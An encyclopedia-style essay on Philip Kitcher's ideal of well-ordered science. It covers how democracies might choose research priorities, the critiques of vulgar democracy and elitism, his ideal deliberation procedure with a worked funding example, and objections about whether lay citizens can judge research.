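# Well-ordered science: democratic ideals for choosing research priorities

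## Who chooses research questions, and by what standard

Well-ordered science is an ideal for how a democratic society should decide what to research. The philosopher Philip Kitcher set it out in 2001 and revised it in 2011. On his account, a society's science is well ordered when its research agenda, the moral limits on its investigations and how it uses the results all match what ideal deliberators would decide. A research agenda is the set of questions a society investigates and the resources it gives to each. Ideal deliberators are imagined representatives of the public who are fully informed about possible research and take one another's needs seriously. The decisions they would make are a standard for judging the choices of real institutions.

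The ideal of well-ordered science responds to scarcity, since scientists can think of far more questions than any society can pay for. *Well-Ordered Philosophy* (Jung, Kaiser and Seide 2013) notes that a democracy therefore needs some way to pursue certain lines of inquiry at the expense of others. Reviewing Kitcher's 2001 book in The New York Review of Books, the Harvard biologist Richard Lewontin gave two expensive American examples: $4 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine for studying the basic structure of matter, and $3 billion for the Human Genome Project, whose backers offered the prospect of curing disease. The government cancelled the collider in 1993 and kept the genome project.

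Both projects promised truths, so "seek the truth" would have been useless advice here. In *Organizing Inquiry*, a chapter of the 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher points out that the surest way to avoid believing anything false is to believe nothing. Scientists risk error because they want significant truth, meaning truth that matters to somebody for some purpose. Kitcher compares science with map-making, a comparison that a review in The Nation picks up. Hikers need a map of elevations and have no use for one of soil alkalinity, though both maps may be accurate. If significance varies with people's purposes, then someone's purposes shape every research agenda, and it is fair to ask whose purposes those are.

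### Choosing questions and judging evidence

Kitcher's ideal, in its original form, concerns the choice of research questions, such as whether to fund a malaria vaccine or a diabetes drug. Whether the trial data show that the vaccine works is a separate decision. The public gets no vote on it, even after choosing the question, and may have to accept an answer it dislikes.

Philosophers of science have mostly worked on the second decision. In *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, Kitcher (2013) says that the field has looked for general accounts of confirmation, theory and explanation since 1950 and, in his judgement, has not found them. In his 2001 book, he asks instead how a community should organise research to promote its collective values. Those values normally include knowledge for its own sake, along with others such as health and the rights of the people on whom scientists experiment.

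Choosing research questions and judging evidence are not entirely separate decisions. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence a scientist should demand depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong. Wrongly declaring a drug safe, for example, does more damage than wrongly dating a fossil to the Jurassic. Kitcher accepts the argument, and in 2011 he extended his ideal to cover when a community certifies a result as public knowledge. But the claim about research agendas does not depend on that extension. Matthew Brown observes in a review of Kitcher's 2011 book that people who want to keep moral and political values out of judging evidence can still grant that the choice of projects depends heavily on them.

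### Who chooses now

No single body sets the research agenda. Legislatures set budgets and occasionally save or cancel a particular project. Agencies divide the money among programmes. In the United States, Congress funds the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation, but rotating panels of working scientists review their colleagues' proposals and, according to Lewontin, make the final decisions in practice. Companies pay for research they expect to profit from, and donors pay for research on causes they care about. Scientists choose problems that suit their training and equipment. AI systems also increasingly propose and select research questions.

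These choices add up to an agenda that nobody chose as a whole. Judging it requires a standard, and Kitcher first considers an objective one, on which some ends are worth more than others, there is a correct way to trade them off, and research functions well when it produces the most value by that measure. He does not claim to refute this view, but he doubts that anyone can say what is good for a person while ignoring what that person would want on reflection, and he sees no workable way to add up objective welfare across a population. So he starts from people's preferences, within a society that already honours democratic ideals. That leaves open whose preferences should count, and whether they should count as they are or only after people have learned something about the options.

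### Vulgar democracy

The simplest answer is to count everyone's preferences as they stand. Under this standard, which Kitcher calls vulgar democracy, a society should pursue a project if and only if a majority would vote for it. A committee or agency could meet this standard without a vote by reliably choosing what the majority would have chosen.

Kitcher thinks letting people's existing preferences set research priorities is a very bad ideal, because those preferences often rest on impulse or ignorance and so don't reflect even what is good for the people who hold them. He predicts a "tyranny of the ignorant", in which voters dismiss work whose importance takes some training to see, favour quick benefits and concentrate resources on a few fashionable topics. He also cautions that a scientist can't conclude from losing a grant that the ignorant are in charge, because a fully informed public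 might also have turned the project down.

Untutored opinion also does harm indirectly, because scientists learn to appeal to it. Kitcher's example is the Human Genome Project, whose champions told Congress about coming medical breakthroughs. Most of the scientists had a deeper motive, which was to equip biology to tackle large questions about physiology and development, with medical benefits a long way off. Kitcher thinks this real case was probably sound and that an informed public might well have accepted it. But the case made to Congress created pressure for quick results and drew attention away from what sequencing would deliver first, which was a flood of genetic tests for conditions that doctors could do little about, with the prospect of discrimination against people who tested positive. The physicist David Goodstein, who disagrees with Kitcher about almost everything else, concedes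 in American Scientist (2002) that many researchers have fallen into the "embarrassing habit" of promising material benefits to get money for whatever interests them.

### Elitism and Vannevar Bush's report

Kitcher uses the term elitism for the view that those who know more should choose research priorities if the public knows too little. Under internal elitism scientists alone set the agenda, while under external elitism they share the decision with what he calls paymasters, the outsiders who fund research and its applications. He describes many affluent democracies as externally elitist, with groups of scientists constantly pushing for the internal form.

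*Science, the Endless Frontier* (Bush 1945) makes the classic case for scientists' control of research. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, ran the American government's wartime research office. In November 1944 President Roosevelt asked him how the country could use the lessons of war research in peacetime. Senator Harley Kilgore had already proposed a rival plan for a federal science agency. According to The Nation, its board would seat one representative each of labour, agriculture, consumers and industry alongside only two scientists. Kilgore also wanted federal money for the social sciences, which many people then saw as a way to spread the benefits of technology more fairly. The historian Daniel Kevles records in a 1995 essay that Bush and most of the country's leading researchers opposed Kilgore's social-welfare ideas.

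Bush argues that health, jobs and national security all depend on a flow of new knowledge, which comes from basic research, defined as research done "without thought of practical ends". He holds that nobody can predict which investigation will prove useful, though it is statistically certain that some fraction will. He concludes that the state should pay for basic research and let researchers direct it, because progress comes from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice".

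To carry this out, Bush proposed a National Research Foundation run by about nine members. The President would choose them for their interest in the work and their ability to promote it, and none could represent a special interest, which ruled out a board like Kilgore's. The agency would follow five principles. It would have stable funding over several years. Its members would understand how research works. It would give grants and contracts to outside institutions and run no laboratories. It would leave those institutions in control of their policy, staff, methods and scope, which Bush called "of the utmost importance". It would answer to the President and Congress, who could audit its spending. Congress passed a version of the plan in 1950, creating the National Science Foundation. The agency began with a small budget and a narrower remit than Bush wanted, but Carnegie Science judges that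 his model of public money, independent research and review on merit became the template for American policy for the rest of the century.

Kitcher judged that this line of argument rests on "muddled and inconsistent foundations", a verdict the philosopher Dale Jamieson quotes in *Science's Social Responsibility* (2002). Bush justifies public funding by promising taxpayers jobs and cures, but he leaves the choice of topics to scientists who, by his definition of basic research, aim at neither. Pamuk (2018), in *Justifying Public Funding for Science*, finds nothing in his argument that connects the scientists' choices to the promised benefits. Bush had no evidence that free inquiry was the best route to those benefits, since no country had tried public funding of basic research on that scale, and he gave no argument tying such research to particular outcomes. (The chemist Michael Polanyi offered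 a fuller theory of scientific autonomy in the same decade.) Bush avoided arguing that scientists should decide because they know best what the public interest is, though Pamuk thinks this openly undemocratic case would have been more coherent.

Bush's examples do not settle the matter either. He notes that many leaders in the development of radar had spent the years before the war studying the atomic nucleus, which supports his case. But he also says that penicillin reached the troops in time because the government coordinated and supported its development. Bush would reply that direction helps in developing a drug and hinders in discovering one. He may be right, but somebody must still decide how much to spend on each. Kitcher saw the report as more than a power grab. The Nation quotes him calling it "a thoughtful and rightly influential brief for science", one that may have been moving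 towards his own ideal.

Elitists also argue that the politicians and firms that fund research must please voters or customers, so the public's wishes shape research without anyone consulting the public. Kitcher answers that a politician or a firm can do better by ignoring a small group if its members are thinly spread across electoral districts and the technology they need is expensive to start. Early neglect can also reinforce itself. Kitcher imagines that women would have preferred a contraceptive pill for men, but that the researchers who developed the first pill never took this into account. The female pill then has a head start, so even if both lines later receive equal funding, the male pill will cost more or have worse side effects. Women may then keep choosing the female pill and appear satisfied with the original decision. Kitcher does not claim that this happened, but the case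 shows how a research agenda could fail a large group without leaving any sign in the market.

Goodstein is unpersuaded and calls himself "an unreconstructed internal elitist". He argues that some scientists have a knack for choosing problems whose solutions shed light on many others, and that the present system tends to identify and fund them. He traces the prosperity of the 1990s to pure research done decades earlier. This supports basic research, but gives weaker support to letting scientists alone choose it. When a 1998 committee defended the NIH by citing its unparalleled record of discovery, Kitcher replied that its funding was unparalleled too. Without a comparison, nobody knows what a different way of choosing research would have produced with the same money. Goodstein reports this reply fairly and answers only that history has no control group, which is true but weakens his own case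 as much as Kitcher's.

A better objection is Jamieson's, that Kitcher uses a "Goldilocks strategy", rejecting two extremes and settling somewhere between them without facing the most plausible version of either. This is partly right, since hardly anyone proposes to run science by raw opinion poll, and Bush himself kept his foundation answerable to Congress. Still, the two extremes illustrate separate defects, uninformed decisions in vulgar democracy and the exclusion of most people in elitism. Lewontin gives an example of the second. He says grant panels are already a working model of informed deliberators, whose members discuss, compromise and reach consensus on what is best for their science. But they represent scientists, and a panel of molecular biologists has little reason to ask whether cleaner air or safer workplaces would prevent more illness than another round of gene studies.

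### Deliberation as an alternative

The obvious solution is to include everyone but inform them first. Kitcher draws on deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions get their authority from reasoned discussion among equals and not from a count of votes alone. People's preferences may change during such a discussion as they learn facts and hear what others need. Kitcher uses the term "tutored preferences" for what a person wants from research after learning what each line of inquiry could yield and why it matters.

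Political scientists have built small working versions of citizen deliberation. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study an issue and give a verdict; citizens' juries are one kind. A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they receive balanced information and discuss it, to measure how far their opinions move. Well-ordered science rests instead on hypothetical deliberation, a discussion that never takes place but whose imagined outcome serves as a standard. Kitcher even thinks that carrying out his full procedure with a whole population would probably be an extraordinarily bad idea, since real participants are imperfect and their time is valuable. Brown sees a tension here with the democratic tradition of John Dewey, the American pragmatist whom Kitcher claims to follow. Kitcher seems content to let an elite decide, provided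 that it reaches roughly the conclusions an ideal discussion would have reached. Dewey would have wanted citizens to take part, even if the result were somewhat worse.

### Kitcher's two books

Kitcher taught philosophy at Columbia University and came to these questions partly by sitting on the panel that advised the Human Genome Project on its ethical, legal and social implications. *Science, Truth, and Democracy* appeared in 2001, after a decade of quarrels over whether scientific knowledge is a social construction. In the first half, Kitcher defends a modest realism, the view that science can discover truths about a world that exists independently of human thought. In the second half, he argues that this leaves open which truths to look for, and he offers well-ordered science as the standard for choosing them.

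*Science in a Democratic Society* (2011) starts from a different worry, the loss of public trust in scientists over evolution, genetically modified crops and climate change. It extends the ideal beyond the choice and use of research to the certification of results, public access to knowledge, and dissent. Brown notes that in 2001 scientists could work out which questions were significant and tell the deliberators, whereas in 2011 the significant problems are the ones that an ideal conversation would single out. That conversation also includes more people. The deliberators of 2001 represented the citizens of the society paying for the research, and only had to learn about the needs of outsiders. The 2011 definition, which Jung and colleagues quote, requires a conversation "embodying all human points of view".

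## The ideal procedure, step by step

Kitcher introduces his procedure in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* with the example of a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. Each member proposes something, explains why it appeals and says how much they want it. They learn more about the options and how the others see them. Nobody wants to force the rest into something they would hate, so they settle on a plan that an initial vote might not have produced.

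A society choosing its research is in a similar position, except that its members know far less about their options than a family knows about films and restaurants. They also have more to decide, since they must divide money, equipment and staff among projects, rule out morally unacceptable methods, and choose how to use the results. Most of Kitcher's procedure is about dividing resources, and he reuses that part, with small changes, for choosing how to use the results.

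The procedure begins with whatever preferences people have. Each citizen could have a separate ideal deliberator, or one deliberator could speak for many people with a similar outlook, as long as groups are represented in proportion to their size. Kitcher is indifferent between the two arrangements.

### Tutoring with significance graphs

The deliberators first learn what research could offer them. Kitcher wants them to see why each line of inquiry matters, both for practical purposes and for understanding the world. He uses a significance graph to show this, a diagram of questions, claims, techniques and equipment, with arrows showing which of them matter because of which others.

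*Regarding scientific significance* (Magnus, 2008) gives an example from research on syphilis. Before anyone had found the bacterium that causes the disease, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season. Few people would care about that for its own sake, but it might give a clue to the cause or a treatment, which mattered because people want to be healthy. In the graph, arrows run from human health to the cause and treatment of syphilis, and from there to climate and season. Once researchers had found the bacterium, the arrows into the climate question disappeared and questions about the bacterium became significant. A graph therefore shows what people in a field know at a particular time, and they have to redraw it as they learn more.

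Anyone who follows the arrows back far enough reaches something that people care about for its own sake. In *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, Brown (2010) identifies two such sources in Kitcher's account, practical goals and natural curiosity. Natural curiosity covers broad questions, such as how living things grow or what the past was like. Kitcher expects most people to see the point of these questions without the promise of material benefit. Magnus gives the example of a child gazing up at a fossil Tyrannosaurus in a museum. If curiosity did not count, every truth would matter only as a means to a practical end, and cosmologists would have to justify their work by its spin-offs.

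Brown thinks curiosity is too weak a basis for this much of the theory. Kitcher had dismissed grander accounts of the aim of science, such as finding the laws of nature, by asking why achieving that aim would be so valuable. Brown asks the same about the things people are naturally curious about, and finds that Kitcher says little beyond calling this kind of curiosity healthy. The objection weakens Kitcher's theory of why science matters more than it weakens his procedure, because deliberators only need to know that they are curious about something, and how strongly, to put it on a list.

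A significance graph contains no weights, however, so it can't settle whether the origin of galaxies matters more than arthritis. It also can't settle how to combine the views of people who care about different things. Magnus raises both gaps against the philosopher Jeremy Simon, who read Kitcher as saying that the whole purpose of the deliberation is to produce a graph for the community. On Magnus's account, the deliberators choose what matters in itself, and scientists then use the best current knowledge to work out which other questions bear on it. This also allows people to support a project for different reasons. One deliberator may want scientists to clone sheep because it would advance developmental biology and another because it would help ranchers, and the budget is the same either way.

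After the tutoring, each deliberator considers how the possible research bears on goals they already had. Someone who fears going blind, as a parent did, may discover research on the retina that addresses that fear. Each person ends up with a list of outcomes they want from research and a measure of how much they want each one. Kitcher assumes that ideal deliberators can absorb all this information, though critics doubt that real citizens could.

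### Exchange and the collective wish list

The deliberators then explain their lists to one another and listen to each other's reasons. Kitcher assumes that they respect one another's wishes and want a list that leaves nobody substantially underrepresented. They also know that they will be dealing with one another for a long time and can't expect people in very different situations to keep sacrificing what they want. Their preferences change again, this time because they have recognised what others need.

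Tutoring corrects ignorance, but exchange is also needed to correct self-absorption, since a person may understand every field of science and still want all the money spent on their own illness. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, calls the safeguard against ignorance a "cognitive restriction" on the deliberators and the safeguard against self-absorption an "affective restriction".

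Next the group tries to agree on one list of outcomes, with a weight for each. If everyone writes down the same list with the same weights, that is the collective wish list. Since this is unlikely, Kitcher provides fallbacks. Each deliberator identifies all the lists they could accept as fair, even if they would prefer another. Suppose one accepts lists A and B, another accepts B and C, and everyone else accepts only B. List B becomes the collective wish list because it is the only one everyone considers fair. If several lists are acceptable to everyone, the group votes among those. If none is, it votes on all the lists that anyone found fair.

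Majority voting can fail to produce a clear winner when there are three or more options. Suppose three equal groups of deliberators rank three lists. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the deliberators then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever list wins, a majority would have preferred a different one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short set of conditions that look like minimal requirements of fairness and consistency.

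Kitcher concedes in a footnote that his procedure isn't immune to such problems, but he hopes they come up only in far-fetched situations, so that the standard still serves his purpose. That hope is reasonable if discussion has reduced the options to a few lists that everybody finds fair. It is less reasonable if the deliberators have found no such list and must vote on many. Kitcher names no voting rule for that case, and different rules can pick different winners from the same ballots. Voting also discards what the deliberators recorded about how strongly they want each outcome, because mild and desperate preferences count equally on a ballot.

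### Experts and the arbitrator

The finished wish list contains outcomes, such as a cure for a disease or an answer about the early universe, rather than projects, because the deliberators do not yet know which projects are likely to deliver those outcomes. To find out, they need experts, whom they identify through chains of deference. The public defers to scientists in general. On a question about parasites, scientists defer to biologists, biologists to parasitologists, and parasitologists to the few people who work on malaria vaccines. The experts at the end of the chain estimate the probability that a given project will produce a given outcome.

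Kitcher disqualifies any expert with a personal stake in the project. He admits that in reality the most competent experts may all have one. But since the deliberation is imaginary, he can stipulate ideal experts who know everything the real ones know and have no stake in it.

When people disagree about whom to trust, or the experts give a wide range of probabilities or contradict one another, Kitcher keeps all the estimates. The deliberators' report records which groups gave which figures, and how much support each group has among deliberators who know its track record. Keeping every estimate avoids declaring one side right in advance, but it doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, and whether anyone can forecast research well is a serious question.

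The wish list and the estimates go to a disinterested arbitrator. For each possible size of the research budget, the arbitrator considers every way of dividing the money that respects the moral limits and picks the one with the highest expected utility. Let x be an allocation of the budget, wᵢ the weight of outcome i on the wish list, and pᵢ(x) the probability that allocation x will bring about outcome i. The arbitrator chooses the x that maximises

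Σᵢ wᵢ × pᵢ(x)

The arbitrator multiplies the value the deliberators place on each outcome by its probability, then adds up the results. Kitcher gives the rule only in prose. Writing it as a simple sum assumes that the value of one outcome does not depend on whether another occurs. That assumption fails when two projects serve the same need, since a cheap cure for malaria would make a vaccine less urgent. A fuller version would assign values to combinations of outcomes.

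If the arbitrator can't decisively rank the best allocations, the deliberators receive all of them. When experts disagree, the arbitrator favours the allocations that best fit the majority view among the people whom deliberators most often regard as experts. Kitcher doesn't formalise this, and says only that the arbitrator should proceed as intelligent and reasonable people do when experts disagree.

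Finally, the deliberators choose how much to spend on research overall and which agenda to follow at that level, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote. It makes sense for them to set the total, because a larger research budget means higher taxes or less money for schools and roads, and the arbitrator's wish list includes no weights for taxes or other public spending.

### A worked example

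Suppose a rich country can fund two of three equally expensive projects: a malaria vaccine, a treatment for dementia, and a search for the nature of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity helps hold galaxies together. Experts put the chances of success with funding at 0.6 for the vaccine, 0.2 for the dementia treatment and 0.3 for dark matter, and at zero for any project without funding. The citizens divide 100 points among the three outcomes. Kitcher's arbitrator would use only the weights in the last row of the table. The other rows show what the rule would have recommended if the deliberators had stopped early.

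| Weights used | Malaria vaccine | Dementia treatment | Dark matter | Best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untutored | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 70 × 0.2 = 14 | 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 | Dementia and dark matter (21.5) |
| Tutored | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 40 × 0.3 = 12 | Dementia and dark matter (22) |
| After exchange | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 30 × 0.2 = 6 | 30 × 0.3 = 9 | Malaria and dark matter (33) |

At the start, many citizens have watched a relative decline with dementia, and hardly any have met someone with malaria. Tutoring changes their weights considerably. They learn what dark matter has to do with the formation of galaxies, and that the prospective dementia treatment would slow the disease but not reverse it. The same two projects still win. If the country could have funded only one, tutoring would have changed the choice from dementia to dark matter.

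During the exchange, people from countries where malaria is common describe what it does to their families, and the citizens raise its weight from 10 to 40. Malaria and dark matter are now the best pair. Dementia loses its place because the dementia treatment is less likely to succeed than the dark matter research, even though the citizens want both results equally.

Some of the experts' errors would matter more than others. The malaria vaccine would keep its place as long as its chance of success was above 0.15, so the experts could be badly wrong about it without affecting the decision. But if a rival group put the chance of a dementia treatment at 0.4 instead of 0.2, dementia would score 12 and displace dark matter. The arbitrator would then need to know which group the deliberators trusted more.

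### Moral limits and applications

The arbitrator needs to know the moral limits before comparing allocations, and the deliberators set them in a separate discussion. Kitcher assumes that a limit always rests on somebody's rights. Deliberators may disagree about who has rights (whether animals or human embryos do, for example), what those rights are, or whether research, like war, can justify suspending them. They defend their views by appeal to principles and revise them in response to what others say. If they still disagree, they look for a position that everyone accepts as a fair representation of their differences. If they can't find one, they take a majority vote.

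A minority that loses the vote can still receive concrete concessions as well as respect. Suppose that some deliberators oppose experiments on monkeys that the majority would permit. The group can give less weight to outcomes that only such experiments could achieve, or spend more to pursue outcomes by methods that everyone accepts. Kitcher gives no rule for how far the majority should go.

He thinks that real institutions come closer to the ideal in setting moral limits than in setting research agendas. The crimes of the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, led to systematic oversight of experiments on people. This oversight deliberately includes people with varied perspectives, and nearly everyone agrees on a core of rules.

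When research produces results, the deliberators decide what to do with them. They revise their wish list, because the findings may have changed their view of what matters since they chose the research. The experts then update their estimates, and the arbitrator offers new options for obtaining practical benefits at various costs. Findings that only satisfy curiosity are simpler to handle, since the deliberators need only decide how to pass them on to new scientists and the public.

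Kitcher uses the Human Genome Project to illustrate what he calls the problem of parochial application, in which people use a principle to justify one line of work and overlook other work that the same principle supports. One reason given for the project was that genetic tests could help prevent the births of children who would suffer from devastating diseases. Deliberators who accepted that aim would also have to consider other ways of sparing children a very poor quality of life. By Kitcher's estimate, about a million American children were living in apartments that exposed them to toxic levels of lead. Techniques for removing lead already existed, but there was no programme to clean up their homes. Kitcher finds it plausible that society neglected these children because the people likely to live in such apartments belonged to ethnic minorities.

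### Matching the outcome

Institutions may use any method that reaches the decisions ideal deliberators would make. Magnus even allows that a benevolent central office might be best at reaching them. For science to be perfectly well-ordered, institutions must also pursue each project as efficiently as the moral limits allow.

Larroulet Philippi clarifies this by distinguishing ideal procedures from ideal outcomes. If the ideal is government by free and fair elections, a country can find out who should govern only by holding an election. Kitcher's ideal for the research agenda is an outcome, the set of projects that the deliberators would choose, and a society that could identify those projects another way wouldn't need the procedure. This leaves reformers free to choose their institutions. But the ideal then depends on somebody working out what the deliberators would choose, and on people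 having reasons to obey a decision that nobody made. Critics have attacked Kitcher on both points.

Kitcher's preferred approximation is "enlightened democracy". Scientists would tutor a group of decision-makers, who would also hear every point of view that is reasonably widespread in society, in a condensed version of the ideal deliberation. Kitcher did not claim to have shown that this would work better than elitism, and said in 2001 that the sociological evidence needed to settle the question did not yet exist.

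Kitcher builds his standard on people's preferences, so it measures whether a society has done as well as it could, given its own understanding of what is worth pursuing. Science that meets this standard is well ordered in the weak sense. It is also well ordered in the strong sense if an objective good exists and the society's collective values conform to it. Suppose that animal suffering matters objectively, but a society's deliberators give it no weight, even after full tutoring and respectful discussion. Their science could be well ordered in the weak sense but not in the strong one, and the fault would lie in their values rather than in how they organised research.

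The standard depends on a society's factual beliefs in much the same way. Bacon, Boyle and Newton all took alchemy seriously, so Magnus concludes that well-ordered science in their day would have included some alchemy. Kitcher recognises a danger of conservatism, since deliberators who share a prejudice may see no reason to fund the research that would expose it.

Kitcher denies, though, that the standard would approve almost anything. He says it would reject research that greatly benefited one part of society but harmed another. It would usually reject an agenda devoted entirely to curiosity, and also one devoted entirely to practical needs unless these were extremely urgent. Jamieson is unconvinced. He imagines a policy that brings enormous benefits to everyone except the very worst off, who lose so little that they hardly notice. Kitcher may dislike this policy, but Jamieson sees no argument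 that would stop ideal deliberators from adopting it without assuming the conclusion. Jamieson is right about the arbitrator's rule, which adds up weighted chances regardless of who gains. Any protection for the worst off has to come earlier, from deliberators who hear about their situation and adjust the weights, or from a moral limit based on their rights.

### From one society to all human points of view

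In the worked example, people from malarial countries persuaded the citizens of a rich one but had no vote. This follows Kitcher's 2001 design, which he chose from several possibilities. In the narrowest, the citizens who pay for research deliberate among themselves and consider only their own needs. He rejected it because a rich country's ability to pay may come from historical accident, or from past injustice towards the people it would ignore. In the widest, representatives of all humanity deliberate. He thought this looked hopeless, since many of the participants would not share democratic ideals or see themselves as partners in a common enterprise. Either the tutoring would fail to create mutual understanding, or it would change the representatives so much that they could no longer speak for the people they came from.

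That left two compromises, one admitting some outsiders as full members and the other letting outsiders explain their needs to citizens, who would then decide. Kitcher preferred the second because it took in more viewpoints while keeping a shared democratic framework. He gave future generations a similar status, requiring the deliberators to think about them but giving them no vote. He said he had no compelling defence of this choice.

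Under this arrangement, whether outsiders get help depends on how far the exchange changes the citizens' priorities. If it had raised the weight on malaria from 10 to only 15, with dementia and dark matter each losing 2.5 points, the vaccine would have scored 9 and the dementia treatment 9.5, and the country would have kept funding research on dementia and dark matter.

*Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher 2009) applies the ideal globally, discussing how the world's spending on medical research should relate to the suffering that each disease causes. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher's ideal deliberators represent all human points of view, including "those of people yet unborn" (quoted in Larroulet Philippi).

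The change fits the wider theory of ethics in the 2011 book. As Brown explains it, people should accept an ethical conclusion if and only if an ideal conversation would endorse it. That conversation would include all present and future humans, and perhaps sentient animals. The participants would engage fully with one another and aim at a serious equality of opportunity for everyone to have a worthwhile life. If that is the test for ethical conclusions in general, there is little reason to let the citizens of one country settle research priorities alone.

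Jung and colleagues summarise the newer conversation in three stages. First, the deliberators learn about current research and future options and state their preferences. Next, they compare and modify those preferences. Finally, they assess the consequences for their society, for people elsewhere and for future generations. They still find experts through chains of deference. When experts give incompatible forecasts, the deliberators receive all of them, with the grounds for each and the forecasters' track records. In Kitcher's 2001 version, the arbitrator reconciled such forecasts.

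Significance graphs are also no longer central, because the conversation now determines which problems are significant. Brown notes that the graphs remain only as a communication tool, to help deliberators avoid short-sighted choices.

The later version covers certification, public access, and the context of submission, which is the term Irzık and Kurtulmus use in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science* for who may contribute findings to the common stock of knowledge and what ethical standards their work must meet. For certification, ideal deliberators decide how close to the truth a result must be, and how reliable the methods behind it must be, before a community accepts it.

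Giving everyone a place in the conversation answers the objection that the 2001 version left outsiders dependent on the sympathy of the rich. But it brings back the difficulty that had led Kitcher to reject a deliberation of the whole species. The 2011 version requires participants to be fully committed to mutual engagement. This ensures that they understand one another, but not that they represent everyone, because someone who speaks for people who reject equality must already be committed to treating others as equals. Magnus had found a similar problem in the 2001 version. He argued that some people, such as a zealot who sees science as the enemy of faith, cannot take part even in imagination, because the idealisation would remove what makes them who they are. He proposed excluding them, which is hard to reconcile with a conversation that must include all human points of view.

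## Whether lay citizens can judge research priorities

Kitcher stipulates that ideal deliberators absorb everything their tutors tell them. Real citizens have jobs, little free time and, in most cases, no scientific training since school. To judge whether a new search for dark matter deserves money, a person would need to know why earlier searches failed, whether the new detector is sensitive enough, and what physicists would learn if it found nothing. Specialists take years to acquire this knowledge, much of it by doing research. A panel of citizens therefore seems to face a dilemma. If its members disagree with their tutors, they have probably misunderstood something, and if they agree, the organisers could have consulted the tutors alone.

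Kitcher's account of science makes the objection harder to dismiss. The philosopher Jaana Eigi (2016), in *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science*, notes that Kitcher describes scientists as "cognitively limited biological entities". His example is Lavoisier, a founder of modern chemistry, who sometimes forgot his own earlier arguments. Science copes with such lapses because many researchers work on a problem and correct one another over years. Kitcher does not similarly explain how citizens would cope, though they would have to keep track of everyone's needs as well as the facts. Irzık and Kurtulmus likewise doubt that a representative group could learn enough climate science in a few weeks to judge for itself the evidence that humans are warming the planet.

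### Dividing the work

Defenders of lay involvement reply that in Kitcher's procedure, citizens weigh the outcomes and experts estimate the chances of reaching them. A physicist knows far better than a bus driver whether an experiment is likely to find dark matter, but neither a physics degree nor a medical degree teaches anyone how much that discovery would matter compared with a treatment for dementia. Scientists may even be worse placed than outsiders to make the comparison. Eigi points to Kitcher's view that a kind of myopia leads them to overrate the importance and promise of their own fields.

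Kitcher tells a story about scientists who offered to develop a vaccine for the children of an African tribe. After some thought, the tribe's representatives asked for a vaccine for their goats instead, because the children would not survive without the herds. The scientists knew more about vaccines, but they had misjudged which one the children needed.

This reply resolves much of the dilemma. A citizen can accept every probability the experts supply and still rank the projects differently, so a panel that agrees with its tutors about the facts is not redundant. But the goat story doesn't fit the division of labour neatly, because the tribe's representatives told the scientists what they wanted and also supplied a fact about what kept their children alive.

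### Local facts and loaded concepts

Eigi gives a fuller example from the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in northern England after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Government scientists predicted that radioactive caesium in the sheep would soon fall, but it rose, because they had not allowed for local conditions. The scientists then advised farmers to move the animals from the hills to the less contaminated valleys. The farmers knew that valley grass was scarce and needed for winter feed. The scientists later spread a mineral on test plots to see whether it would absorb the caesium, and fenced sheep in to graze there. The sheep were used to roaming, so their condition deteriorated, as any of the farmers could have warned, and the scientists abandoned the experiment.

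However, the farmers were experts of another kind, and a random sample of citizens would probably have known no more about hill grazing than the scientists did. The case is a good reason to consult the people research is meant to help, but it is much weaker evidence that people chosen by lot can correct experts.

Values can also enter through the concepts that experts use. Eigi takes an example from the philosopher Hugh Lacey, who argues that modern crop research treats a seed as a biological object to be judged by its yield. Some farming communities see a seed as part of a planting cycle and a local way of life, which high-yield commercial farming may displace. If tutors ask a panel to choose between two ways of raising yields, neither option reflects the concerns of members who care about that way of life. Eigi concludes that citizens need a chance to challenge the experts' categories,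 and Kitcher's procedure has no stage for this.

The two examples suggest that scientists and citizens have to inform each other, particularly when the value of research depends on whether people will be able to use the results. They don't give citizens a reason to overrule a physicist on the sensitivity of a detector.

### Who tutors the tutors

A scientist who explains a field to a panel usually works in it and would like it to receive more money. Eigi sees a conflict between the two roles Kitcher gives scientists. As tutors they should be disinterested, but as members of society they may plead for the projects that give their lives meaning. Kitcher argues elsewhere that ambition can be good for science, because rivals pursue different approaches and look for one another's mistakes, but he describes no mechanism that would make similar use of a tutor's ambition.

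Even an honest tutor can steer a panel by choosing what to tell it. In Kitcher's example of the contraceptive pill, a tutor could truthfully tell women who wanted a pill for men that it would be slow and expensive to develop, and the women might reasonably drop their request. Yet the time and expense would be at least partly the result of past neglect, so the tutoring would lead to more neglect. Eigi thinks well-ordered science could prevent new cases of this kind more easily than it could correct old ones.

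Framing can do similar damage. In *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong describe "misidentified dissent", which arises when organisers present an issue as a clash of positions without finding out why people disagree. Suppose a panel on genetically modified crops starts by dividing into supporters and opponents. One opponent worries about health and another objects to companies patenting seeds. More safety research might satisfy the first but not the second, so a panel that treats them as one camp may recommend the wrong research.

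Citizens who don't feel able to judge the science may also defer to their tutors. Irzık and Kurtulmus say that Kitcher's one-way tutoring "smacks of indoctrination", and that he takes citizens' trust in their tutors for granted even though his book is about the loss of that trust. They want organisers to choose tutors without conflicts of interest, tell citizens about the tutors' credentials and affiliations, and make sure the scientists listen and respond to criticism. Citizens who can't follow the evidence can still assess the person presenting it, for instance by asking whether other scientists respect the tutor's work, or whether the tutor has refused to share data or ignored refutations.

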